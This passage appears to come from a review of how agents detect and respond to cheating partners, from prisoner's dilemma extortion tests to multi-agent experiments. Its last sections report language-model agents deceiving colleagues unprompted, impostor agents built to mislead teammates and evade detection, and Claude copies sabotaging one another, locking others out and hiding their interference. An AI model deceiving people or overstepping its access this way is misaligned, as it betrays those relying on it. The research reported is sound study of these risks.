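An agent that wants to recognise an extorter can look at how often its partner cooperated after each of the four outcomes. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the conditions that these rates must meet. Let p₁ to p₄ be the partner's rates of cooperation after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection. With the payoffs above, the partner is an extorter if

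p₁ = [2(p₂ + p₃) + 1]/3, p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ < 1.

A real record almost never meets the first condition exactly. In an example from Knight and colleagues, a strategy with an extortion factor of 2 has true rates of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. Over 20 rounds against a partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting, its observed rates were 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. With those values of p₂ and p₃, the first condition requires a p₁ of 0.72, but the observed p₁ was 1.

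They therefore measure how far the observed rates are from the nearest strategy that would fix the scores in this way, and estimate that strategy's factor χ. An agent should suspect extortion when the distance is small and the estimated χ is above 1. The next table applies their formula to that record and to the four standard rules, using each rule in full.

| Record or strategy | Squared distance | Estimated factor |
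|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds of the extorter | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0.06 | −2.9 |
| Always-cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.24 | 16 |

Even this short record gives a factor close to the true value of 2. The table also shows that the agent needs both the factor and the distance. Tit-for-tat and always-defect have small distances without being extorters, and win-stay-lose-shift has a high factor but is far from an extortionate strategy.

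The test can only use outcomes that occurred. If both players always cooperate, the record doesn't show how the partner behaves after a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the partner's overall rate of cooperation, which makes any strategy that has cooperated throughout look like an unconditional cooperator. Raising the distance below which a partner counts as suspicious reduces misses but increases false alarms.

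### Why extorters do badly in a population

Knight and colleagues used the test in a tournament of 204 strategies. Three extorters, with factors of 2, 3 and 4, outscored their partners in about 86% of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd. They averaged about 1.8 points a round, because they and their partners both defected around two thirds of the time. The winning strategy averaged 2.94 points and outscored its partner in only 23% of matches. Tit-for-tat came 69th with 2.64 points and never outscored a partner.

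The leading strategies had been trained by computer to maximise their scores. They cooperated with one another and behaved like extorters towards many weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that a strategy can recognise its partners and defend itself against extortion. But these strategies also used what they learned to exploit partners that couldn't defend themselves.

Glynatsi and Knight generated 1,000 random pairs of partners and searched for the best strategy against each pair, among strategies that depend only on the last round. The best strategies had a median squared distance from extortion of 0.17 and a mean of 0.34, so they were often not extortionate.

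Extorters do especially badly when they are common, because they meet each other. None of them cooperates after mutual defection, so two extorters end up with 1 point each. With an extortion factor of 3, a lone extorter among unconditional cooperators earns 3.73 points to the cooperators' 3, and a lone cooperator among extorters earns 1.91 to the extorters' 1, so either strategy spreads when it is rare. In a population of these two strategies, the scores are equal when 44% are extorters, and everyone then averages 2.5 points. Among tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from each other, a lone extorter earns only 1, so extortion can't spread.

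*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider family of strategies that Press and Dyson described. These strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, unless they can recognise each other and so avoid the losses from playing each other.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can't be the long-term outcome in a well-mixed population, but that extorters can help cooperation begin. The payoffs suggest how this happens. An extorter among permanent defectors earns 1 point, the same as they do, so extorters can become more numerous by chance. An unconditional cooperator would earn nothing among the defectors but earns 1.91 points among the extorters, so cooperators can spread once extorters have replaced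 the defectors.

### A second network that judges the first

The checks described so far use statistics that a researcher chose in advance. An agent might instead learn to evaluate its own decisions. *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025) pairs a neural network that chooses actions with a much smaller second-order network that evaluates how well the first is doing.

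The first network tries to reconstruct the game image it received. The second network takes the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and makes a high or low "wager" on the first network's decision. During training, a high wager counts as correct if the latest reward is above a running average of recent rewards, and otherwise a low wager does. Errors in the wager also adjust the first network, so it learns from both its results and its confidence. Many versions add a "cascade", in which the network's activity builds up over 50 small steps instead of one.

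Vargas Mazuera tested the design in four games from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. Players in these games harvest shared resources, compete for territory or run chemical reactions. He reports higher rewards in the games with simpler social demands, but not in the most complex ones. In all four games, the agents settled into stable behaviour sooner. The second-order network on its own did not consistently beat an agent without one.

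He calls these results preliminary, and each version had only three training runs, enough to detect only a large difference. Training took more than four times as long with both the second network and the cascade, but only 4% longer with the second network alone. In one of his simpler perception tasks, every version with the cascade in its main network improved by a similar amount, whether or not it had a second network, so some of the apparent benefits of self-monitoring may come from the cascade. Stable behaviour isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an agent can settle into letting a partner exploit it.

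The wager also doesn't measure how reliable a partner model is, because it doesn't distinguish a low reward caused by bad luck from one caused by a poor decision or a partner that has started to cheat. The running average gives the latest reward a weight of 45%, so after five rounds its earlier value counts for only 5%. If a partner begins to exploit the agent steadily, the average soon falls to the new level, and ordinary fluctuations then decide whether the wager is high or low. The receiver in the ultimatum game avoids this problem because it compares its earnings with its model's prediction, which doesn't fall just because the partner has been taking more.

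## Responses to a recognised cheater

The receiver in the ultimatum game rejected every offer once its alarm went off, so both it and the sender lost money. An agent that suspects cheating can also find another partner, warn other agents, trade in a way that leaves the partner little to take, or give up some of its own payoff to fine the partner.

| Response | Cost to the agent | What the agent needs to know | Effect of a mistaken accusation |
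|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold cooperation | Whatever the partner would still have given | How the partner behaves when the agent cooperates | Starts a feud or ends a good relationship |
| Punish | The price of each fine, and possible retaliation | Who defected, and whether a fine will change that | Makes honesty less worthwhile |
| Leave | The search, and the risk of a worse partner | How good the available partners are | Gives up a good partner |
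| Warn others | Little, unless the accused retaliates | Enough to convince agents that saw nothing | Costs an honest agent partners it has never met |
| Make the exchange safer | Slower and smaller trades | Whether the partner has done its part yet | Delays one trade |

### Withholding and punishing

In a pair, an agent that withholds cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, harms only the partner it suspects. *When Punishment Pays* argues that a separate punishment is useful only in larger groups. In a public goods game, for example, each of five players can put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. If one player stops contributing in protest, every other player loses 0.6 points, including the honest ones, whereas a fine can target the cheater.

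In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with strong and weak players and the option to punish. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

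Punishment can be more effective in groups, though not immediately. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could fine their members earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. But the fines raised contributions, and earnings rose over the rest of the game.

These gains depend on seeing who cheated. In *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in “Noisy” Social Exchange*, Bornstein and Weisel (2010) found that punishment was much less effective when cheating was less obvious. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found that people were still very willing to punish on highly inaccurate evidence. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens explain that fining cooperators or letting defectors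 escape punishment encourages people to defect rather than cooperate.

A short calculation shows how the two errors combine. Suppose cheating gains an agent g points, and the others fine anyone they take for a cheater S points. If they miss a share m of cheaters and wrongly fine a share f of honest agents, honesty pays better when

S > g/(1 − m − f).

If a group misses 10% of cheaters and wrongly fines 10% of honest agents, the fine has to be 1.25 times the gain from cheating to deter it, and an honest agent loses an eighth of that gain on average. If both error rates are 30%, the fine has to be 2.5 times the gain, and an honest agent loses three quarters of the gain on average. A group can therefore make up for poor detection with heavier fines, but its honest members lose more to mistaken fines.

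### Who pays for punishment

An agent that punishes a cheater bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits if the cheater reforms. Each agent would therefore rather leave punishment to others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) shows that in a public goods game, contributors who never punish always earn more than those who pay to fine defectors. Punishers can fine these contributors too, but then someone has to fine the punishers who don't, and so on.

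Another problem arises once everyone cooperates, according to *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014). Nobody then has to punish, so agents willing to punish earn the same as those that aren't. Unwilling agents can become common by chance, and cheaters can then return. One remedy is a punishment fund that everyone is meant to contribute to beforehand, because it reveals who isn't contributing even when nobody cheats.

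Programs that learn for themselves have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, trained groups of five such agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their partner, an agent in another pair, or both, depending on the version. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3.

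In one set of simulations, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish, and none came to cooperate. Public reputations and a free choice of partners made no difference, although a punisher could in principle have gained a good reputation and better partners. When the refund was 12 points, for a net gain of 2, every version of the group came to cooperate.

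The simulation gave the refund only when the target had defected, so the refund also helped agents detect cheaters. Even with that help, groups whose members punished their own partners at first punished many cooperators, and their cooperation rose sharply only after about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. Groups that relied on outsiders to punish cooperated more, but they never quite stopped punishing cooperators and earned less in total.

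### Leaving and warning others

An agent that leaves a cheater doesn't have to reform it. *To Punish or to Leave* explains that if every agent can leave, exploiters become isolated and miss the benefits of cooperation. How well leaving works depends on which other partners are available.

With the earlier payoffs of b = 3 and c = 1 and a 90% chance of another round, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worth 20 points, while an agent that tries to cooperate with a cheater loses 1. If 20% of all agents are cheaters, a random stranger is worth an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 1 = 15.8 points. But cheaters keep losing their partners, so they are more common among agents looking for one. If all the cheaters are looking and only a tenth of the honest agents are, 71% of the available partners are cheaters, and a new partner is worth an average of 5 points. That is still better than staying with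 a known cheater. However, an agent that leaves an honest partner by mistake loses 15 points plus those spent on the search, which is close to the 17 points it would lose by defecting on that partner permanently.

People seem to consider how easily their partners could find someone else. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates*, participants reciprocated more and punished less when they thought others could easily form new relationships. Given the choice, they stayed with partners who reciprocated and left partners who punished them. Punishing an honest partner by mistake can therefore drive that partner away. It is less clear whether leaving works better than retaliating, partly because some models examine leaving without comparing the two, as *Repeated games with partner choice* notes.

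If an agent leaves a cheater without warning others, the cheater can start again with a partner who knows nothing about its past. A warning prevents this by passing on evidence. Some language-model agents also report misconduct to outsiders. The accumulated evidence about an agent is its reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each agent a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated, fell by 1 when it defected, rose by 2 when it punished a defector and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Agents that could choose partners learned to pick cooperators nearly every time.

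A reputation score's usefulness against cheaters depends on what it records. A score that counts only cooperation and defection penalises an agent for refusing to help a known cheater, so agents have less reason to defend themselves. If the score covers only the latest move, a cheater can cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. If it is a lifetime total, a partner that defects in every tenth round still gains 8 points every ten rounds, so its reputation keeps improving while it cheats.

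Dasgupta and Musolesi assumed that all reports were complete and honest. Suppose instead that some are mistaken or malicious, so that a report is only as reliable as a single defection was in the earlier example with 5% cheaters. One report then gives a 32% chance that the accused is a cheater, and a second, independent report raises it to 81%. If the second agent is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 32%, however many others repeat the same report. Listeners therefore need to know where a report came from as well as how many agents are making it.

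Agents that receive a report of cheating also need to consider the reporter's motives. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that agents competing for partners may punish cooperators to lower a rival's standing. A false report could do the same with less effort. A cheater could also accuse its victims before they accuse it.

### Making cheating less profitable

An agent can avoid much of this trouble by risking less in each exchange. If two agents split a trade into ten equal parts and take turns, a cheater can steal only a tenth of the goods. As in the repeated game, the agents should not both know which part is the last.

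Learning agents developed a version of this without being told to trade. In the simulation in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents gathered fruit and greens by day and stayed near a campfire at night to avoid a penalty. An agent earned 1 point per step for eating both foods together and 0.1 for eating only one. Agents could put down half a unit of food or pick food up, but the game had no trading action.

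After about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents began to exchange food in pairs. The two partners stood a cell apart, each put down half a unit, and then they swapped places and collected what the other had left. Meeting on a single cell would have been simpler, but Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance gave an agent time to take its offer back.

To test this, Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat. It either picked up its own food again once its partner had put some down, or went for the partner's food without offering any. In every pair they tested, the partner took back the food it had offered. This caution is a little surprising, because an agent lost only 0.5 points if it lost half a unit of food and gained about 4.5 from a completed exchange, so an offer would be worth making even if partners reciprocated only slightly more than 10% of the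 time. Garbus and Pollack suggest that guarding the food may have been worthwhile because it gave the partner a strong reason to offer something in return.

The agents were less careful about outsiders. An agent from the other pair stole food from seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs stopped trading after a theft or refused to start trading while an outsider was beside them. In a separate run, one agent regularly left some greens for a third agent before trading with its partner. When the researchers prevented this gift, the third agent got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the gift to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse for the animal than losing it.

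An agent using drop-and-swap only has to see whether its partner has put anything down, without judging the partner's character. A false alarm does little harm, since the agent can take its food back and offer it again. But the method works only for things an agent can take back, which excludes information and finished work.

### Early systems with learned detectors

The strategies in earlier sections could count defections because each move was labelled as cooperation or defection. In a game where agents walk around and gather things, no single step is plainly a defection, so researchers have trained neural networks to judge the partner's behaviour.

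Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then blended them to produce intermediate levels of cooperation. A separate network estimated how cooperative the partner was from its behaviour. The agent then played slightly more cooperatively than that estimate, a graded form of tit-for-tat. This small surplus allowed two copies that both started out selfish to work their way up to full cooperation. Against a partner that switched between cooperation and defection, the agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating. Its estimates became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, since the partner could change again before the agent had adjusted.

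Sun, Chang and colleagues used a detector to organise a boycott in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Four agents obeyed a limit on how many apples they could pick at a time, and a fifth broke it. The detector classified each agent as compliant or defective. Compliant agents then learned from a reward equal to their own harvest minus B times the average harvest of the agents classified as defective.

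| Strength of the boycott (B) | Average harvest of the four compliant agents | Harvest of the rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976 | 1,063 |
| 1 | 950 | 892 |
| 2 | 910 | 818 |

The fifth agent would have harvested 985 apples by obeying the limit, so breaking it left the agent better off without a boycott but not when B was 1. Each compliant agent gave up 26 apples when B was 1 and 66 when B was 2. None could choose to keep its apples and leave the boycott to the other three, because the adjusted reward was built in.

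In that experiment the detector was a simple rule that never made a mistake. A second experiment needed a trained classifier, which became more accurate with longer observation. Sun and colleagues left open how detection errors would affect the boycott. An honest agent boycotted by mistake would have little reason to keep obeying.

### Adaptive punishment

A method published in May 2026 learns what counts as defection without a stated rule or labelled examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, first train a network to find the partner's most harmful actions. The network sees what the agent sees, along with the actions of everyone except the partner, and gives each action open to the partner a probability σ. Training maximises

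J = E[−r + β·H(σ)].

Here r is the agent's own reward in that time step if the partner's action is drawn from σ. The term −r pushes probability towards actions that hurt the agent. H is the entropy of σ, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and β sets its weight. The entropy term keeps the network from putting all the probability on the worst action. In the ideal case, each action's probability is proportional to e^(−r/β).

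An action counts as a defection if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of available actions. For example, with the payoffs of Stevens and colleagues, an agent that cooperates gets 1 point if its partner cooperates and −10 if its partner defects. With β at 10, the network would give defection a probability of 75%. The threshold for two actions is 50%, so the agent would treat the move as a defection.

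The agent then fines the partner with probability p. The weight of the fine is

w = σ(action taken)/σ(most harmful action).

The partner loses w·δ and the agent loses w·c, where δ is the full fine and c is the agent's full cost of imposing it. To set the probability p, the agent divides the game into windows of equal length and checks whether the partner's defections fell from one window to the next. p is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment seems to have failed. The first two windows count as successes by default. Against a partner that always defects, p falls to 1/2 in the fourth window, 1/3 in the fifth and 1/9 in the eleventh.

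Tang and colleagues calculate how large the fine must be in the public goods game described earlier. A player that contributes nothing saves 1 point and loses 0.6, so it gains 0.4. If each of the four others fines it δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ is above 0.4, that is, when δ is above 0.1. In their simulations, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost of punishing they tried. A fine of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost no more than 0.4, so the result also depended on the cost of punishing, which the formula leaves out.

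They also tested the method in four grid games where every agent used it. The scores below are the group's total rewards before subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them.

| Game | Temptation | Full method | Untrained network | p fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Taking the partner's coin earns 1 point and costs the partner 2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Clearing snow gives everyone 6 points but costs the one who clears it 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
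| Stag hunt, 4 agents | A hare earns 1 point alone; a stag yields 10 to share but takes at least two hunters | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | Some agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which cuts the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The trained network was essential. The adjustable probability made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and had little left to punish. It mattered against a partner that always defected, because an agent without it kept paying to impose useless fines.

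The method learned faster than the other methods tested in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game, and it was the only one that kept agents away from the forbidden berries in the foraging game. One of the other methods gave agents an extra reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins, so rewarding punishment can backfire.

Tang and colleagues avoid such payments, but they remove the free-rider problem rather than solve it. Their agents learn how to play, while a fixed rule decides when they punish. An agent that could drop the rule would avoid the cost of punishing and still benefit from everyone else's fines. The probability of punishment also falls, so a cheater that ignores the fines for long enough will hardly be fined at all. The fixed partners in the tests always cooperated, always defected or moved at random, so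 none tried to outlast the punishment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only in fairly simple environments.

### Harm is not always cheating

The network detects harm to the agent, which a partner can cause without cheating. Suppose the agent plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. With β at 1, the ideal network gives paper a probability of 67%, far above the threshold of one third, so the agent would fine its partner in full for winning. It could also fine a tit-for-tat partner for retaliating, because the retaliation lowers the agent's reward even if the agent defected first.

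The threshold is also relative. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one action exceeds the threshold unless all are equally likely. If a partner can give the agent either 3 points or 5, giving 3 counts as a defection and draws the full fine, because it is the worst action available. Tang and colleagues found that fines rose with the severity of defection within a game. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for the two partial amounts, and 0 for the full amount. But these weights compare a partner's options with each other and don't measure how much harm the partner did.

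This weakness can't show up in the four grid games, because in each of them the actions that hurt others are also the ones the group would want to prevent. In the foraging game, most of the harm from a forbidden berry comes later, but the formula counts only the reward in the same time step, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the method worked there.

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines exploitation differently. An agent is exploited if it earns less by cooperating than it would have earned by learning on its own, and the difference measures how badly it is exploited. He applied this definition to a game in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and collect 1.1. Agents could reward each other for help. One agent learned to stop rewarding the other,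 which kept pulling the lever and so earned less than the 0 points it would have got by staying put. When Chelărescu let agents refuse rewards, both the exploitation and the cooperation ended.

His definition wouldn't penalise a partner for winning a fair contest if the agent still did as well as it would have alone. But it can miss a moderate cheater. With the payoffs of Stevens and colleagues, an agent that always cooperates with a partner that defects in every tenth round averages −0.1 points a round. Two agents that learn only to defect do worse, at −1 each, so by this measure the partner isn't exploiting the agent. The network of Tang and colleagues would flag each of those defections, along with many innocent moves. Neither definition depends on whether the agent had cooperated first, which separates a cheater from a partner defending itself.

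## How language-model agents handle cheating partners

A language-model agent is an AI system that runs on a large language model and acts over many steps, often using tools and sending messages to other agents. It can judge a partner by what the partner writes and does, so it can catch contradictions that wouldn't show up in a record of moves. But the partner can also mislead it through writing. Experiments since 2023 have tested whether such agents notice cheating, whom they blame, and whether their response helps.

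### Cooperation without protection

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate and fight over territory. In this version, a player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a player that disarms leaves its supply centres open to invasion.

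The agents ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Most achieved high welfare by disarming together, but they were highly vulnerable to agents designed to exploit them. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one such experiment for each set of exploiters, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They also proved that on a simplified board with at least six players, disarming early can be stable if the others jointly seize the supply centres of anyone who breaks the arrangement. The arrangement fails if the players disarm two years before the end, because they have too little time left to retaliate. The language-model agents seem to have disarmed without this deterrent.

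*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage one uncooperative agent can do. Four agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, and in each of up to 12 rounds they talked and then decided how much to take. In the test runs, one agent followed a plan for exploiting the others. A separate model drafted several plans, rejected those that broke the rules, and scored the rest on how well they fitted the intended behaviour, their expected gain, how persuasive their messages were and how hard they would be to detect. It then revised the highest-scoring plan after every round.

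| Model | Rounds the resource lasted with four cooperators | Rounds it lasted with one defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The defector shortened the resource's life in every group except the weakest, which used it up in one round even without a defector. When everyone cooperated, only the two GPT models always preserved the resource for 12 rounds, so some collapses in the other groups may reflect poor management rather than exploitation. Planning made the defector more destructive. On a combined measure of stability, groups kept 51% of their normal score when the defector used a single unchecked plan and 16% when it used the full planning procedure.

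The last column averages six kinds of behaviour. Greedy agents and agents that grabbed resources first destroyed the resource fastest. In one sample plan, the greedy agent announces that it is taking the maximum every round. Such an agent is easy to recognise, so a failure to recognise it can't fully explain why those groups did badly. Groups lasted longer with an agent that lied about its intentions, and longest with a "punisher". In a sample plan, the punisher takes at most 8 units a round until somebody exceeds that limit, then takes 40 in every later round. Under the definition used here, it is an unforgiving retaliator rather than a cheater.

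Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't measure whether the other three agents identified the defector, and they tested no defences.

### Noticing a lie

The AI company Anthropic tested lie detection more directly on its own Claude models in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

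A listener could average all the reports or exclude a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second approach. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

In the scout task, the source that disagrees with the others is the liar, but in Anthropic's second test a dissenter could have a fact the group needed. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the facts that should have led them to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that distrusted every dissenter would do well in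 the scout task and badly in this one. Anthropic therefore doubts that making agents generally more sceptical would help.

The scouts made factual claims that other scouts could contradict, but a liar who offers bad advice with plausible reasons is harder to catch. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied such a liar in a team of four agents playing chess, all running on Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. On each turn, the strong chess program Stockfish gives the team four possible moves of different quality. Each agent analyses one of them, reads the others' analyses and recommends a move, and then the four vote. Their opponent is Stockfish at a weaker setting.

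In some games, one agent each turn is an impostor. It privately works out how good its move is, publishes a false assessment, and argues for a weak move that is not bad enough to give it away. Le Mercier and colleagues used an automated search to develop 240 versions of the impostor, favouring those that did more damage and escaped detection.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then read complete discussions to pick out the impostors. It missed 61% of them, and 30% of the agents it accused were honest. Its most common mistake was to classify an agent as honest because it seemed to argue sincerely for a plausible move, which is how the impostors tried to appear.

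### What makes agents doubt a colleague

Agents sometimes become suspicious without being asked to look for lies. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company chat in which AI agents assign their employees to two projects. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take one project each. Bob is on the first, and both women privately refuse to work with him because of repeated harassment. Their agents learn this from private messages that they must keep confidential. Each agent therefore tries to get the second project for its employee without saying why, while the agent for Dan, the product manager, keeps asking for reasons.

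In the main experiment, 135 of the 140 agents running on seven openly available models pursued this aim, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Their colleagues had to work out whether to believe them, as a cheater's partners do, although these agents weren't strictly cheaters because they hadn't taken a benefit in an exchange.

Taraz and colleagues used a language model to count how often agents doubted each other. It read the agents' private reasoning in 82 runs with a stricter confidentiality instruction and found 187 doubts, spread over 60 runs. Agents had firmly concluded that a colleague was being untruthful in 93 of these and only suspected it in 94. They raised and then dismissed another 26 doubts. Dan's agent, which was chairing the discussion, doubted others most often.

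| What the agent doubted | Number of doubts |
|---|---|
| A colleague's account of what people had said or agreed earlier | 95 |
| A colleague's claim about its own situation | 46 |
| A reason that seemed to be a pretext | 27 |
| Another factual claim | 14 |
| A selective account | 5 |

Half of the doubts were about the earlier conversation, which every agent could look up, and few were about pretexts or selective accounts. But when Taraz and colleagues classified the agents' deceptions under the same confidentiality instruction, 41% of agents misled others with true statements and 28% made false claims. Agents may be better at catching a false statement than at noticing when a true one is given in place of the real reason. The comparison is rough, because the two counts cover somewhat different runs and one agent can have several doubts.

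The counts also don't measure how often the doubts were justified, because the model that read the reasoning recorded what agents believed without checking it against what their colleagues had done.

Agents voiced 62% of their doubts in the company chat. They mentioned another 18% only to their own employee and gave no outward sign of the remaining 20%. In one run, Carol's agent concluded that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling conflict, listed the hours when Alice was free, and asked her to switch projects. In another, Bob's agent concluded that Carol was refusing on principle, but kept this to itself and asked Dan to decide. Nothing in the simulation forced anyone to accept an assignment, so voicing a doubt gave an agent little power over the result.

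### Separating excuses and errors from cheating

Taraz and colleagues also gave Alice's agent a possible excuse for refusing Bob. George, another of Alice's colleagues, asked for an hour of her time at 4pm, the only time Bob could hold his project's first meeting. Alice's agent explicitly cited the clash as a reason for refusing Bob's project in 28 of 70 runs. The conflict was real, but the agent could easily have resolved it, since in control runs where Alice had nothing against Bob, it asked George to pick another time or turned down his 4pm slot in 58 of 62 cases.

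A colleague who sees only the message can't tell an honest conflict from this excuse, but can find out by offering to remove the obstacle. When Bob suggested a later time, the agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol still refused, and said that scheduling wasn't the problem after all. Some of the agents in the 82 runs reasoned similarly, and distrusted any obstacle that a colleague could easily have worked around. The test has little downside, because an honest partner with a real scheduling problem benefits from the offer.

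The chess study separates deception from incompetence by replacing the impostor with an honest agent that plays badly. Scores are in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +100 means that Stockfish rates the team's final position as better by about one pawn. Le Mercier and colleagues treat differences below 100 as too small to matter. Each figure is the median of 20 games. A single agent playing alone scored 0.

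| | Four honest, capable agents | One honest but weak agent | One early impostor | One highly developed impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | +198 | +91 | −116 | −284.5 |
| **Agents warned of a possible impostor** | +46.5 | +64 | +72 | +145 |

A weak but honest agent hurt the team much less than a deceptive one. The weak agent reduced the score by 107 points, while the impostors reduced it by 314 and 482.5. A weak agent's errors aren't aimed at any particular outcome and the others can outvote it, whereas an impostor actively tries to persuade them.

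Warned agents failed to make this distinction. When one agent was weak but honest, they accused it. When all four were honest and capable, they assumed there was an impostor, although they had been told only that there might be one. They accused each other, and sometimes concluded that they themselves must be the impostor. Anthropic's listener was instead too trusting, since nobody had given it a reason to be suspicious.

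### Whether a warning is worthwhile

Le Mercier and colleagues advise against warning agents, but their own results suggest that the answer depends on how common impostors are. The warning reduced the score by 151.5 points when there was no impostor and raised it by 429.5 against the most developed one. If q is the probability that the team contains such an impostor, the warning helps when

429.5q > 151.5(1 − q),

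or when q is above about 26%. Against the early impostor, the warning gained only 188 points, and the threshold is 45%. These are rough figures, because medians don't average in this way.

The evidence that a needless warning does harm is also weaker than it appears. The difference between warned and unwarned teams was highly significant in a test that combined four measures, but one of these was the amount of reasoning before each vote. The warning raised that amount from 133 to 235 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), so the test could have detected a difference even if the warned agents had played as well as the unwarned ones. Warned agents chose the best available move on 66.9% of turns, compared with 69.1% for unwarned agents.

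It is unclear how often agents will meet a deceptive partner outside such experiments. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built text games that give an agent opportunities to misbehave, and told five recent models to play to win. The models attempted betrayal in 49.7% of episodes and deception in 54.8%. These rates are above both thresholds, but the games were meant to tempt the models, so the rates are a poor guide to the share of cheaters in ordinary work.

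### Partners that run on the same model

The agents in a group often run on the same model, so each could in principle learn something about its partners by considering what it would do itself. Doing so would have helped the agents in another of Anthropic's experiments. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Some agents shut the others out of the system or disguised their own interference.

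This was a false alarm, because every agent was only following its instructions. An agent that assumed its partners had reasons like its own would have judged them much more accurately, even though the same assumption made the simple perspective-taking agent fail badly in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. They apologised, removed their malicious code, agreed on a truce and asked a human to decide. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. However, the stronger models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

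Agents in the company simulation projected more readily. In 62 of the 82 runs, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist was also avoiding Bob, usually because its own employee was. The guess was correct, but only because Taraz and colleagues had given both women the same secret. Such guesses could also change how an agent behaved. In one run of the main experiment, Alice's agent first proposed Carol for Bob's project. After reasoning that Carol might also want to avoid him, it stopped pressing her and offered to take the matter to their manager together.

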